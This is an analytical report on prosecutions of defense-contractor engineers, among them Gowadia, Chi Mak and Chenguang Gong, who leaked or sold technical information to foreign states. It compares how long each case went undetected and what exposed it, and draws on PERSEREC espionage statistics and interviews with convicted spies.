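| Keeping defense information without authorization | 15 | Guilty |
| Money laundering | 19 | Guilty |
| False tax returns for 2001 and 2002 | 20, 21 | Guilty |

The acquittals concern the earliest dated talk and a file whose title suggests ordinary aerodynamics. The jury may have accepted that an expert could discuss exhaust systems in general from public knowledge, but objected to predictions for a particular missile. Jurors gave no reasons, so this is only a guess.

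In January 2011 Chief Judge Susan Oki Mollway sentenced Gowadia to 32 years in prison on counts 6 and 8, with shorter concurrent terms on the other counts. He was 66, and Mollway expected him to leave prison in his late 80s (Associated Press, 2011). The appeals court upheld the convictions on July 28, 2014, and Mollway rejected a further challenge in October 2015.

In June 2026 tportal reported that Gowadia was still serving 32 years in the highest-security federal prison, in Colorado, but that appears to be out of date. The court reportedly cut his sentence to 27 years in August 2024, and he has reportedly moved to a prison medical center in Missouri, with release due in October 2028. That release date is consistent with the shorter sentence, since 27 years from his arrest in October 2005, less the usual credit of about 15 percent for good behavior, ends in the fall of 2028.

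### Basic physics, or secrets?

Gowadia's lawyers accepted that he had given China a nozzle design but argued that he had drawn it up from unclassified, publicly available information. Gowadia testified that the law did not allow the government to classify basic physics, that his material had appeared in open literature, and that some of it came from student work. He also argued that the government had never owned the nozzle information because he had produced it after leaving the classified programs.

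Gowadia said that he could not have disclosed the B-2's real lock-on range because the aircraft had not been built when he worked on it. He testified that his figures were guesses and that he made some of them up to market himself. He also said that the cruise missile nozzle was pointless, because cruise missiles have small engines and fly low, and that American ones all have round nozzles.

Prosecutors could point to Colonel Vincent's testimony about training to shoot down cruise missiles with the AIM-9, which suggested that a cruise missile's heat does matter. For the export charges, the judge told jurors that they could convict only if the government proved that the information was not in the public domain. The jurors heard Gowadia's arguments about open literature and convicted him anyway. Prosecutors also had some seventy pages of notes that Gowadia wrote for federal agents over nearly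 two weeks in October 2005, in which he admitted sharing "military secrets" and technical knowledge he had acquired on systems like the B-2. He later claimed that agents had threatened him and his family. Judge Helen Gillmor held hearings over six days and did not believe him.

The argument from basic physics is weaker than it first appears. Any engineer can learn from a textbook that cooler exhaust is harder to see, but not which solutions a stealth program tried and dropped, or how far to trust a prediction. An engineer who spent years in such a program can start from the approaches that worked, even if he writes down only equations that a student would recognize. Gowadia's foreign customers could have bought the textbooks, and in his letter to the Swiss official he promoted himself by citing what he had achieved with the B-2. His experience also makes his guess about the B-2's lock-on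 range more useful than a stranger's.

The defense had one serious grievance, a March 2009 ruling by Gillmor that Gowadia could not argue at trial that the government should never have classified the information. He could argue only that the information did not relate to the national defense. His lawyers challenged this ruling on appeal and then withdrew the challenge. In 2015 Mollway rejected most of his remaining claims because he had already lost on them or had failed to raise them in time. No court therefore examined whether the Air Force had classified too much.

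No one had to separate what Gowadia remembered from what he looked up in the classified papers he still had. Ken Sorenson, one of the prosecutors, told reporters that "we litigated know-how", meaning knowledge that a person derives "in whole or in part" from classified work. The words "in part" leave a wide gray area for an honest consultant.

### How investigators found him

According to Kidwell, Gowadia's suspicious activities surfaced after he aggressively marketed his services. Court papers describe a more concrete lead, a customs inspection of a shipping container from Singapore to Honolulu that listed Gowadia as both sender and recipient. An x-ray showed a stack of papers 18 inches thick. The FBI found that the papers concerned the B-2 and infrared technology for defeating missiles, and included proposals for Israel, Australia and Singapore. An Air Force officer said some of the contents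 were Secret or Top Secret.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii did not date this inspection, but the customs agency involved took its present form only in 2003. Kidwell did not name anyone who reported the marketing, so it is unclear whether officers inspected the container because of an informant's tip or learned of the marketing through the inspection.

The investigation was under way by April 2004. That month, officers searched Gowadia's bag at the airport as he left for Hong Kong and Singapore, and found presentations on infrared technology. When he returned, they searched his luggage again and copied his laptop. The officers had a warrant for the second search from the secret court that handles foreign intelligence cases, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Denying Defendant Noshir S. Gowadia’s Motion for Disclosure of FISA Applications*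 (2009). To get such a warrant, the government must show probable cause to believe that the target is an agent of a foreign power.

Gowadia made the last of his six trips to China in June 2005, fourteen months after agents copied the laptop. The file about the missile's heat signature, which led to one of his two longest sentences, has the date March 20, 2005 in its name. Agents may have waited to arrest him because they were gathering evidence, or because they did not yet understand the China connection. In her later summary of the FBI affidavit for the house search, Mollway mentioned customers or contacts in many countries, from Italy to Singapore, but not China. Agents searched his house on October 13, 2005, and he told them about China in the interviews that followed. They arrested him on October 26.

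Detection took about eighteen months, counted from the Swiss letter of October 2002 to April 2004, compared with roughly twenty years for Chung. Gowadia was easier to find because he needed customers and sent proposals to strangers in several countries, while Chung dealt with a few people who already knew him. Gowadia also put classified papers into a container that had to pass through customs.

The eighteen months are a minimum, however. Gowadia crossed the US border 16 times between 1992 and 2001. Prosecutors indicted him in November 2005, and the general five-year time limit meant they could charge only export violations from November 2000 onward. If he sold restricted advice in the 1990s, the trial was unlikely to reveal it.

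### Knowledge that leaves with the engineer

Most of the measures Boeing relied on in Chung's case would not have helped with the nozzle design, which Gowadia developed about seventeen years after leaving Northrop. By then Northrop had no authority over him, and after 1997 he had no security clearance for the government to review.

Better document control would have helped somewhat. Gowadia admitted that he had kept classified material and used it for business. Agents seized 40 boxes, weighing about 500 pounds, from his house, and some of the documents inside were visibly marked as classified. McKeown described one document from which Gowadia had cut out the word "secret", and others that he had cut up to hide where they came from. It is not clear when he took the documents or from which employer. Without them, his proposals might have been less detailed and the government would have had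 a weaker case, but he would still have known how to design a low-signature exhaust.

Several other measures could have reached him, although none is a complete answer.

An engineer's promise to protect classified information does not expire when he changes jobs or loses his clearance. This lasting duty made it possible to prosecute Gowadia, but it did little to restrain him because he had persuaded himself that the information was not secret. He testified that he knew the Air Force's guide listed B-2 data as classified and that he disagreed with it. A yearly conversation with someone who could tell him what he was allowed to discuss would at least have removed that excuse.

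**Review of outside work.** Gowadia needed an export license before he helped a foreign military with stealth. He openly offered foreigners a product that closely resembled his old project. Few people have led work on a stealth bomber's exhaust, so an official could easily have checked what they were advertising and whether they held licenses. The same check on every retired aerospace engineer would mostly turn up lawful consulting.

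Gowadia's sixteen border crossings in about nine years were unremarkable for a consultant. His passport would also have been misleading, because he often entered and left China without a stamp. Airline records would have shown his flights to Hong Kong, but only someone who already suspected him would have found them interesting.

Gowadia's tax records were the strongest signal. For 2002 he reported an income of $17,444 and paid $6,455 in tax, but an Internal Revenue Service witness said he owed $54,333. The income he reported for that whole year would have covered little more than one payment on the mortgage that prosecutors described. For 2001 he reported that he owed nothing, but the witness put his real income at $166,908. The Justice Department's statement that he paid no income tax from at least 1997 to 2005 conflicts with the 2002 payment. Tax officials had no particular reason to know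 that he had once held stealth secrets, and the security officials who did know had stopped checking on him. Investigators would have learned a great deal about Gowadia from a financial check, though such a check would probably have missed Chung.

In February 2026, federal agents arrested Gerald Brown, a retired Air Force fighter pilot who had worked for defense contractors as a simulator instructor for the F-35 stealth fighter. Prosecutors accuse him of training Chinese military pilots without a license, under the same arms export law they used against Gowadia. They say he answered questions about the US Air Force for three hours on his first day in China (Lendon, 2026, *Former US F-35 instructor charged with conspiring to train Chinese military*).

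*Retired fighter pilot taught Chinese airmen secret US tactics, feds say* (Rempfer, 2026) reports that Brown lost his instructor's job in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had sexually harassed female airmen, and that he then took a post in China at about $250,000 a year. These are allegations, and no court has convicted him. Analysts who take them seriously differ on what he could have given away. Peter Layton, a former Australian air force officer, told Lendon that a simulator instructor might have taught only takeoffs, landings and instrument flying. Carl Schuster, a former US intelligence official, thought China could gain even from the basics.

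## Other contractor engineers compared: how long each case ran and what exposed it

Chung went unnoticed for about twenty years and Gowadia for about eighteen months. To find out which of them was the exception, this section compares other engineers and technical staff of private defense or aerospace firms whom prosecutors charged over technical information taken for a foreign state or a foreign buyer.

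The rule excludes some similar cases. Peter Lee, a physicist at the contractor TRW, pleaded guilty in 1997 to describing classified laser research to Chinese scientists, but he disclosed it in 1985, while working at Los Alamos, a government laboratory. Abraham Lemma pleaded guilty in November 2026 to conspiring to commit espionage for Ethiopia. He had been an information technology contractor at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, and at two government departments, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). His case concerned intelligence reports, and no firm lost engineering data.

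Gerald Brown, the retired pilot accused of training Chinese airmen, is not an engineer, but he worked for two contractors as a simulator instructor, which could loosely count as technical work. He is the only person charged in 2026 who comes close to meeting the inclusion rule, so the table below lists him, with his case marked as an allegation.

### Chi Mak and the quiet drive

Investigators found Chung through Chi Mak, whose own case ran for nearly as long. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the facts in *United States v. Mak* (2012). Mak was a senior engineer at Power Paragon in Anaheim, California, a contractor that makes electrical systems for Navy warships and submarines. One of his projects was the Quiet Electric Drive. A ship's engine normally turns the propeller through gears, which make noise that enemy sonar can pick up. An electric motor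 can turn the propeller without gears.

By the fall of 2005 the FBI had been watching Mak for more than a year. Agents tapped his telephones, hid a camera in his house and searched his trash, where they found torn-up lists in Chinese and pieced them together. Whoever wrote the lists wanted Mak to join more professional associations, attend more conferences and look out for certain technologies, including submarine propulsion. The Ninth Circuit did not explain what first drew the FBI's attention to him.

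On October 28, 2005, agents arrested Mak's brother, Tai Mak, and his sister-in-law, Fuk Li, at Los Angeles airport before they could board a flight to Hong Kong. Their luggage held a CD that Mak had given his brother, with several harmless files and three encrypted ones. The encrypted files contained export-controlled naval technology, including a paper by Mak on the quiet drive. The government also found his paper on solid-state power switches, which move a ship's electrical load between power sources. Agents then arrested Mak and his wife, Rebecca Chiu, and found many more protected documents in a search of their house.

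The State Department certified that both papers contained controlled technical data. According to the motion by Cardona and colleagues, it did the same for several design documents, including two design reports on the quiet drive dated September 2005, weeks before the flight. An engineer with access to current projects could give a foreign navy newly finished design work.

#### Papers that other engineers had already seen

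Mak's main defense was that he had done nothing wrong by sending his own published work abroad. His lawyers said the information was in the public domain, in part because he had presented it at an engineering conference in 2004. Export rules exempt published information, including information released through unlimited distribution at a US conference that is generally open to the public.

Mak apparently had no permission to present the material. The regulation has a separate clause for information that a government department has approved for release, and nobody had approved this. But the conference clause does not mention approval. Read literally, it would let an engineer legally export almost any unclassified drawing after showing it on a slide, which cannot be what the rule's drafters wanted. An honest engineer could still be confused, since a colleague in the audience could apparently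 take the same slides home to any country.

Prosecutors tried to avoid the question of whether the papers were public by arguing that the exemption never applies to China, but the trial judge did not rule on their motion. He told the jurors to accept that the papers contained the kind of information that warships require, and to decide whether the government had proved beyond a reasonable doubt that the information was not public. But under his instructions, a paper was exempt only if all the information in it was public, so one unpublished test result would have been enough to keep it on the controlled list.

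Jurors also had to find that Mak acted willfully, meaning that he intended to violate a legal duty he knew about, though he did not need to have read the regulations. The encryption probably hurt him on this point, because a person carrying conference papers to relatives has no obvious reason to encrypt them and put them on a disk among innocent files. His employer had also briefed him every year on export-controlled material.

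In May 2007 the jury convicted Mak of conspiring to violate the export laws, attempting to export the two papers, acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to a federal agent. In March 2008 the judge sentenced him to 293 months, a little over 24 years. His sentence was much longer than Chung's, although his papers carried no classified marking. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2012. Mak had claimed that the prosecution punished him retroactively, but the court found that the munitions list already covered the papers when he tried to export them. His wife, brother, sister-in-law and nephew pleaded guilty to related charges. Mak died in prison in October 2022, aged 82.

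#### How long Mak had been at it

The convictions establish an attempted export in 2005 and a related conspiracy. Prosecutors had told the court in March 2007 that Mak had also passed a third document, a proposal for the power system of the planned DD(X) destroyer. The charges listed by the Ninth Circuit include no completed export, so the verdict did not depend on any particular document reaching China.

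The best evidence for the earlier years is a May 1987 letter to Chung from Gu Weihao, the Chinese aviation official. Gu recommended Mak as a safe channel, so he must already have trusted him. The detection lag from that letter to 2004, when the FBI was investigating, was about 17 years. An FBI agent testified that Mak had confessed to supplying China since 1983, which would make the lag 21 years, but agents did not record the interview and Mak disputed their account.

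Mak's case fits the third of the five explanations for late detection, that much of the stolen material was unclassified. But it also shows the limits of that explanation, because Power Paragon knew the material was sensitive and trained him to protect it. The training gave prosecutors evidence that he acted willfully, but it didn't let the company see what he copied at home.

### Chenguang Gong's four weeks

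Chenguang Gong copied more files in a month than most engineers handle in a year, and the FBI searched his home within six weeks of the first transfer. He is a dual citizen of the United States and China. A research company near Los Angeles hired him in January 2023 to manage the design of chips for infrared sensors. The Justice Department's *Engineer Arrested for Allegedly Stealing Trade Secret Technology* gives the dates:

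| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Gong joins the company |
| About March 30 | He begins to copy files from his work laptop to personal storage devices |
| April 5 | He accepts a job at one of the company's main competitors |
| April 26 | His employment ends, and so does the copying |
| May 8 | The FBI searches his temporary home in Thousand Oaks |

Over those four weeks he copied more than 3,600 files to three devices, more than 1,800 of them after accepting the competitor's offer. The files included designs for readout circuits, the chips that turn the signal from an infrared detector into an image. Satellites use such sensors to spot missile launches, and aircraft use them to see incoming heat-seeking missiles. Many of the files were marked "proprietary" or "export controlled".

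He pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of theft of trade secrets. In November a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

Prosecutors said the trade secrets were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but the plea agreement put the intended loss at just over $3.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secret Technology*. Federal sentencing guidelines move to a higher band at $3.5 million, so the figure is more likely to have come from bargaining over the sentence than from an estimate of what the designs would sell for.

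Prosecutors had evidence of Gong's interest in China, but he was not convicted of economic espionage. Between 2014 and 2022, he applied many times to Chinese "talent programs", through which the government recruits experts from abroad. In 2014, while working for a technology company based in Dallas, he sent a Chinese research institute a plan to make high-performance converters (chips that turn analog signals into digital ones) like his employer's. In 2020, he proposed night-vision sensors, and the video for his proposal included the model number of a sensor made by a defense company where he had worked until 2019. In a 2019 email, he wrote that he "took a risk" by traveling to China for the programs while working in the military industry.

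The Justice Department reported applications up to at least March 2022, ten months before he joined the sensor company. It did not report that he offered that company's files to China. Prosecutors called the theft the culmination of a long pattern of stealing to benefit China's military, which is a reasonable reading of his history. But he copied half of the files after an American competitor had hired him, and a juror might have concluded that he wanted them for the new job. Because he pleaded guilty to ordinary theft, the government did not have to argue against that conclusion at trial.

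How long he went undetected depends on what counts as his first disloyal act. The FBI search came less than six weeks after the first copied file, but about nine years after the 2014 proposal. During the 2023 search, agents also found hundreds of documents marked confidential or proprietary from the Dallas company, which he had left by 2015. Two earlier employers had therefore missed conduct that the FBI later pieced together, while the third lost its files but exposed him quickly.

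The Justice Department did not say in its announcements who noticed the copying. Agents had a search warrant within twelve days of his last day at work, so the company had probably already examined his laptop. Moving thousands of files to personal devices leaves records, unlike carrying paper to a car. The change from binders to laptops may be the main reason the copying was discovered, though the company still had to check the records.

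### Thirteen cases side by side

The trigger in the table is whatever first drew investigators to the engineer. Detection lags are rounded. Nine of the thirteen engineers pleaded guilty, so few of these dates have been tested by cross-examination.

| Engineer and employer | Information | Buyer | Detection lag | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Bell, Hughes Aircraft | Radar and missile documents | Poland, on behalf of the Soviet Union | 2 to 3 years | Foreign source | Guilty plea, 1981; 8 years |
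| James Harper, freelance engineer using papers from Systems Control | Missile defense research | Poland | About 6 years | Foreign source | Guilty plea, 1984; life |
| Thomas Cavanagh, Northrop | Stealth aircraft documents | Soviet Union, as he believed | Weeks | Approach to Soviet officials, then undercover agents | Guilty plea, 1985; life |
| Noshir Gowadia, formerly Northrop | Exhaust design, B-2 data | China and others | At least 18 months | Customs inspection, or reports of his marketing | Convicted, 2010; 32 years, reportedly cut to 27 |
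| Chi Mak, Power Paragon | Naval power systems | China | About 17 years | Unknown | Convicted, 2007; 293 months |
| Dongfan Chung, Rockwell and Boeing | Shuttle, rocket and aircraft data | China | About 20 years | Another suspect's papers | Convicted, 2009; 188 months |
| Gregory Justice, a satellite maker | Satellite data | Russia, as he believed | Months at most | Undercover agent | Guilty plea, 2017; 5 years |
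| Wei Sun, Raytheon | Missile guidance files | None identified | Weeks | Questions from company security staff | Guilty plea, 2020; 38 months |
| John Rowe, several contractors | Electronic warfare data | Russia, as he believed | None known before the FBI's approach | Employer's concerns, then undercover agents | Guilty plea, 2024; more than 10 years |
| Shapour Moinian, several contractors | Aviation data | China | At most 4 years | Unknown | Guilty plea, 2022; 20 months |
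| Chenguang Gong, a sensor company | Infrared sensor designs | China suspected, not proved | Under 6 weeks for the files; 9 years from his first proposal to China | Probably the company's computer records | Guilty plea, 2025; 46 months |
| Peter Williams, L3Harris | Software for breaking into computers | Russian broker | 2 to 3 years | Company's leak inquiry | Guilty plea, 2025 |
| Gerald Brown, two contractors (alleged) | Pilot training | China | At most about 2 years | Unknown | Charged, February 2026 |

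Harper and Sun fit the rule only loosely. Harper did not work for Systems Control. He got its documents through his girlfriend, later his wife, who was a secretary there. Sun took controlled files to China on a laptop during a personal trip, and the government did not name a recipient. Williams was a manager, but the unit he ran built hacking tools.

### What first drew investigators

The shortest cases mostly involved engineers who were still looking for a buyer. Cavanagh, who was in debt, contacted Soviet officials in 1984 to offer stealth documents, but the men who came to meet him were FBI agents. Justice sold satellite data to an undercover agent he believed was a Russian intelligence officer. Such cases are short because the first buyer is a government agent. An engineer with no contacts abroad has to approach a consulate, which the FBI watches, or respond to a stranger, who sometimes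 works for the FBI. Gowadia's letters to foreign officials and companies carried a similar risk.

Engineers who already had a handler went longer before being caught. Bell's handler was his neighbor, Marian Zacharski, a Polish intelligence officer working under cover as a machinery salesman. Harper met Polish officers in Europe and Mexico for years. In both cases the warning came from US sources on the Polish side, not from anything at Hughes or Systems Control. Harper also had a lawyer write to the CIA in 1981 without naming him, hoping to trade information for immunity.

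A foreign source can expose a spy however careful he is at work, because somebody on the receiving side has to read what he sends. But a company cannot arrange to have such a source, or count on the government's sources covering the right country. Chung and Mak worked for China in the same years that Polish sources exposed Bell and Harper, but as far as the public evidence shows, no Chinese defector named Chung or Mak.

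Chung's case took the longest to come to light, and it is the only one in the table exposed by another suspect's papers. The two facts are probably related. Chung did not need to look for a new buyer, and any official in China who knew of him kept quiet, so investigators found him only by chance, through a man they were already watching.

Employers played a part in several of the later cases. Rowe had worked as a test engineer for nearly 40 years when his employer dismissed him over security violations and his unusual interest in Russia, which included asking whether he could get a Russian clearance. The FBI then sent undercover agents, and he gave them classified details of how American fighters defend themselves against missiles. He is the table's clearest example of a long-serving engineer whose behavior at work raised the alarm. Chung's surviving letters and journals, by contrast, contain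 nothing that a colleague would have heard at the office.

Raytheon's security staff questioned Sun after his trip, and he at first gave a false account of where he had been. Williams, unlike an ordinary engineer, was able to oversee his company's inquiry into a leak of its software, and he kept selling while the FBI was investigating. The inquiry exposed him only after someone outside his control took it over.

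Starting in 2017, a Chinese contact posing as a recruiter paid Moinian for aviation data. Moinian falsely denied having foreign contacts on background questionnaires that year and in 2020, and he later pleaded guilty to those lies and to acting as an unregistered agent. The questionnaires gave prosecutors an additional offense but could not expose contacts he chose to hide.

### Two contractors accused of leaking to writers

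Two cases from 2026 show how fast an investigation can move when classified material appears in print. Both men are accused of passing intelligence reports to writers in the United States, so neither belongs in the table.

Aurelio Perez-Lugones had worked for a government contractor as a system engineer and information technology specialist since at least 2002 and held a Top Secret clearance for many years, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention*. Prosecutors accuse him of taking classified reports home and sending information from them to a reporter. He first opened reports he had no need to see on October 28, 2025, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. The first article to use the material appeared three days later, based on the dates in Southern Maryland News Net's *PG County Man Charged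 for Unlawful Transmission & Retention*. Agents searched his home and car on January 8, 2026, 72 days after the first access.

Perez-Lugones allegedly took screenshots of reports, cropped them and pasted them into a Word document with a bland name. The Intercept's *FBI’s Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* (2026) explained that the alleged method was meant to defeat printer records. Workplace systems usually log the name of each printed file and who printed it, so a log of file names would have shown nothing suspicious. But his employer could also retrieve copies of the printed pages, including the screenshots. On January 7 he was seen or filmed writing on a notepad while looking back and forth at a classified screen.

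Boeing's drawing database put a date and time on most of the 2002 printouts in Chung's house, but nobody is known to have checked them before he left. Perez-Lugones's employer had better records and a reason to read them. It is unclear whether the print records first raised suspicion or the published articles led investigators to check the records to see who had opened the reports.

He also allegedly told the reporter that he was going quiet for a while to see if people asked questions, according to Cole, Polantz and Voytek (2026), in *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*. The indictment charges him with five counts of transmitting defense information and one of keeping it.

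*Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he 'mishandled classified information'* (Polantz and Cole, 2026) reports that a prosecutor said in court that he had long followed the rules until October 2025. She said he had told agents he was angry about "recent government activity". His lawyers said nobody had accused him of misusing information earlier in his decades with a clearance. If both sides are right, his record gave no hint of what he would do, and he would have passed a background check in September 2025.

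Ian Brinksman, a software developer at a CIA contractor, was arrested on October 23, 2026. The CIA had referred the matter to the FBI, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). He is accused of passing information to a romantic partner who publishes a newsletter. Investigators allege that between March and October he opened five classified reports unrelated to his job, and that matching information appeared in five of her articles.

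Investigators narrowed the suspects by elimination, according to the affidavit as summarized in the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). No more than six people had opened the newsletter's page from the government facility in those months. Of the people investigators identified, only Brinksman had opened all five reports and viewed all five articles. The remaining evidence came from phone records, emails and building entry records.

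Such a match would be strong evidence if people opened reports at random. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 people can open the reports and each report attracts 100 readers. The chance that a given person reads all five would be 1/50 to the fifth power, or about one in 312 million, so a coincidental match would be very unlikely even among 5,000 people. But an analyst who covers the Middle East would open every report on it, so dozens of innocent people might match. The allegation that the reports lay outside Brinksman's duties therefore matters as much as the logs.

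This method needs a published article, from which investigators knew what had leaked and roughly when, and could work backwards to whoever had opened it. A foreign aircraft factory does not publish the manuals it receives, so Boeing had no list of missing documents to compare with its password records and would have had to judge from the pattern of printing alone. Logs would still help against an engineer working for a foreign state, but mostly once somebody suspects him or when he copies as much as Gong did.

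### What a list of caught engineers can show

The thirteen cases are well-known prosecutions, not a full count, so percentages drawn from them would mean little. They do show that an engineer can supply a foreign state for well over a decade while working for a cleared contractor, and that neither a clearance nor annual training necessarily stops him. They also show that a foreign source, a customs officer or a company's security staff can start an investigation.

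Routine reinvestigations and government inspections did not first expose any of the engineers in the table. That counts against relying on those checks to find someone who is already spying, but it does not prove they are useless, because a list of convicted engineers leaves out applicants whom a background check turned away and people who decided not to spy because they expected a check.

The recorded lags may also be too short, because they depend on which letters and records survived. Moinian and Williams may have begun when prosecutors said they did, or earlier, before the first surviving evidence.

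No case that began after 2010 has a lag of more than ten years, but the table cannot yet include an engineer who started in 2012 and will go unnoticed until 2032. Digital records have probably sped up detection, as they apparently did with Gong, but the table alone cannot separate that effect from the absence of long cases that have yet to be discovered.

The list of buyers does not show which countries do most of the spying, because agents find more of what they look for. All five cases that began during the Cold War involved Poland, the Soviet Union or China, whose intelligence services the FBI was watching closely. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative directed prosecutors toward thefts benefiting China. The list may also omit cases that the government declined to prosecute because a trial would expose a source, or in which an embarrassed company let the engineer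 resign.

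## Counts of known spies and interviews with convicted ones

Thirteen prosecutions are too few to yield rates, but the Defense Department keeps a longer list. In 1986, on the recommendation of a commission that had reviewed its security the year before, the department founded the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) to study people who hold clearances. The center has published a series of studies of Americans who spied. The first, in 1992, covered 117 people. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173, and the fourth, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covered 209.

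### Who is on the list

All 209 people on Herbig's list are American citizens. Most were convicted of espionage or attempted espionage. Herbig also included some who never stood trial because they defected, killed themselves or received immunity, provided the evidence against them was clear. Others pleaded guilty to a lesser offense or had worked as unregistered foreign agents. Leakers and people who broke export laws make up a growing share of the list.

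Several coders built the database over the years, following a codebook. They worked mainly from newspapers, biographies and published case histories and did not interview the spies, so a trait that no reporter mentioned usually went unrecorded.

The dates are also less reliable than they look. The coders date the start of Chung's spying to 1979 and his arrest to September 11, 2006. Agents searched his house that day but did not arrest him until February 2008, as Herbig writes elsewhere in the study. If the coders had dated his spying from the B-1 manuals of 1985, he would have fallen in a different period. Gowadia's start date in the database is December 1999, almost three years before his letter to the Swiss official.

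### The 209 in numbers

Herbig divided the list by the year in which each person began spying.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Aged 40 or older at the start | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Worked for a government contractor | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| Held no clearance at the start | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
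| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |

The 1980s stand out because many young enlisted men tried to sell secrets and failed. More than half of that decade's spies either never passed any information or spied for less than a year.

Contractors are a small part of the list, with 30 people in all and 14 since 1990. Their share has roughly doubled, which Herbig attributes to the government's heavy hiring of contractors after the September 2001 attacks. If contractors' share of sensitive jobs also doubled, the increase would not be evidence that individual contractors had become less trustworthy.

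The growing number of spies without a clearance matters more for engineers. Of the 62 people who had none when they began, 21 relied on an accomplice who did have access. Sixteen passed unclassified information, and another five passed unclassified material that was restricted, mostly under export law. Ten drew on memories of earlier classified work, as Gowadia partly did. A better clearance check at the time of the spying would not have helped with these last three groups, because they had no clearance to check.

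Volunteers outnumbered recruits in every period, though only barely in the first. Foreign intelligence services brought in about two-thirds of the 87 recruits, and friends or relatives brought in the rest. Herbig lists Chung as a recruit, although his 1979 letter offering to help China reads more like a volunteer's.

### Motives, and what other people noticed

Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the 209, about half. Loyalty to another country or cause came next with 52, followed by resentment, usually over treatment at work, with 27.

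Money was at least one of the motives for 37 of the 67 people in Herbig's data who began spying since 1990, or 55 percent. Her summary misleadingly puts the share at 28 percent because it divides those 37 by the 134 motives recorded for the group, and many people had several. Divided loyalty was a motive for 30 of the 67, or 45 percent. Of those 30, 17 were naturalized citizens and 13 were born in the United States, so a security officer who looked for divided loyalty only among immigrants would have missed nearly half of the cases.

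Most of the spies earned little. Of the 172 whose payments are known, 94 received nothing. About half of those 94 were caught too early to be paid, and another quarter did not want money. Chung, who got medals and pins, fits this last group.

Herbig also looked for personal crises. The coders found reports that 68 of the 209 people had debt trouble, 44 had unexplained spending during the espionage, and 20 had marital problems in the months before it began. An immediate financial crisis seems to have prompted 16 people to spy, and a conflict at work or with someone close to them seems to have prompted another 16.

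The study has no comparison group, so these numbers may not be warning signs. A third of the spies had trouble with debt, but without knowing how many honest clearance holders did too, nobody can say how much debt raises the risk. The debt figure is also probably too low, since some spies must have had debts that no newspaper reported.

The coders found reports of radically different behavior, before or during the espionage, for only 29 people, or 14 percent. Colleagues who do notice something often keep it to themselves. In a 1994 poll that Herbig cites, the public split evenly between immediately reporting a coworker for breaking security rules and first telling the coworker to stop. In later focus groups, employees were reluctant to report coworkers but said they would if the behavior was serious and clearly related to security. PERSEREC's researchers then drew up a short list of such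 behaviors, including keeping classified material at home.

That list would not have helped much with Chung, whose papers were apparently unclassified. Herbig, drawing on the indictment, writes that Chung did not report his lecture trips to China to Boeing's security managers. So the fourth explanation for late detection, misplaced trust among colleagues, has some general support here but no direct support in Chung's case.

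### What imprisoned spies said

According to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990), researchers from several agencies in the government's Project Slammer used behavioral science techniques to assess convicted American spies directly, in the hope of deterring others.

*Project Slammer* (Maschke, 2003), a post on a website that campaigns against the polygraph, quotes the interim report as calling the polygraph the "consistently most effective" security measure and stating that other security procedures "are not viewed as obstacles to espionage". Maschke objected that the polygraph had never caught a convicted spy. That may have been true of the people in the 1990 study, but it was out of date by 2003. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, did not pass a routine polygraph test in October 1995, and according to Herbig, the result prompted the surveillance that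 led to his arrest.

Both sides should have treated the remark about other procedures more cautiously, because the convicts' opinion is good evidence only that the rules did not stop the convicts themselves. Slammer assessed only people who had spied, so its researchers could not have met anyone the rules had deterred. A list of convicted engineers leaves out those people too.

In the CIA's *Project Slammer* papers, an official acknowledged that the prisoners had a right to speak to people of their choosing but hoped to exercise "a subtle control over interviews". He suggested making the Justice Department or the Bureau of Prisons the single point of contact, which would have made it harder for outsiders to check what the government's researchers had heard.

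Psychiatrists and other researchers have also interviewed convicted spies outside Project Slammer. The psychiatrist Charney interviewed three men who had spied for money and concluded that their underlying motive was an intolerable sense of failure. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, gave a similar explanation. He needed $50,000 to pay off debts, but later said the money mattered because "it said Rick Ames was not a failure".

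Ames may have been right about himself, or he may have found a more sympathetic way to describe greed while in prison. Herbig warns that caught spies tend to judge their past intentions generously, and she prefers evidence from the time of the crime. That kind of evidence is unusually good for Chung, because his letters and journals survive.

### Copying on the way out

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program, which the Defense Department funds, have studied insiders who stole their employers' intellectual property. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues) examines 35 thefts in detail, drawn from a collection of hundreds of insider computer crimes. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) covers thefts that involved foreign governments or organizations.

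The CERT collection is useful for a case like Gong's but less so for Chung's early years, because an engineer who carried paper home in the 1980s committed no computer crime. The PERSEREC list shows a shift toward electronic files, which made up 3 percent of the known ways the earliest group prepared information for handover and 28 percent for those who began since 1990.

A 2009 PERSEREC study that Herbig summarizes found that people who steal from or damage an organization often do so when they leave it, especially if they are forced out. The study recommended that companies treat firings and retirements as critical times for security.

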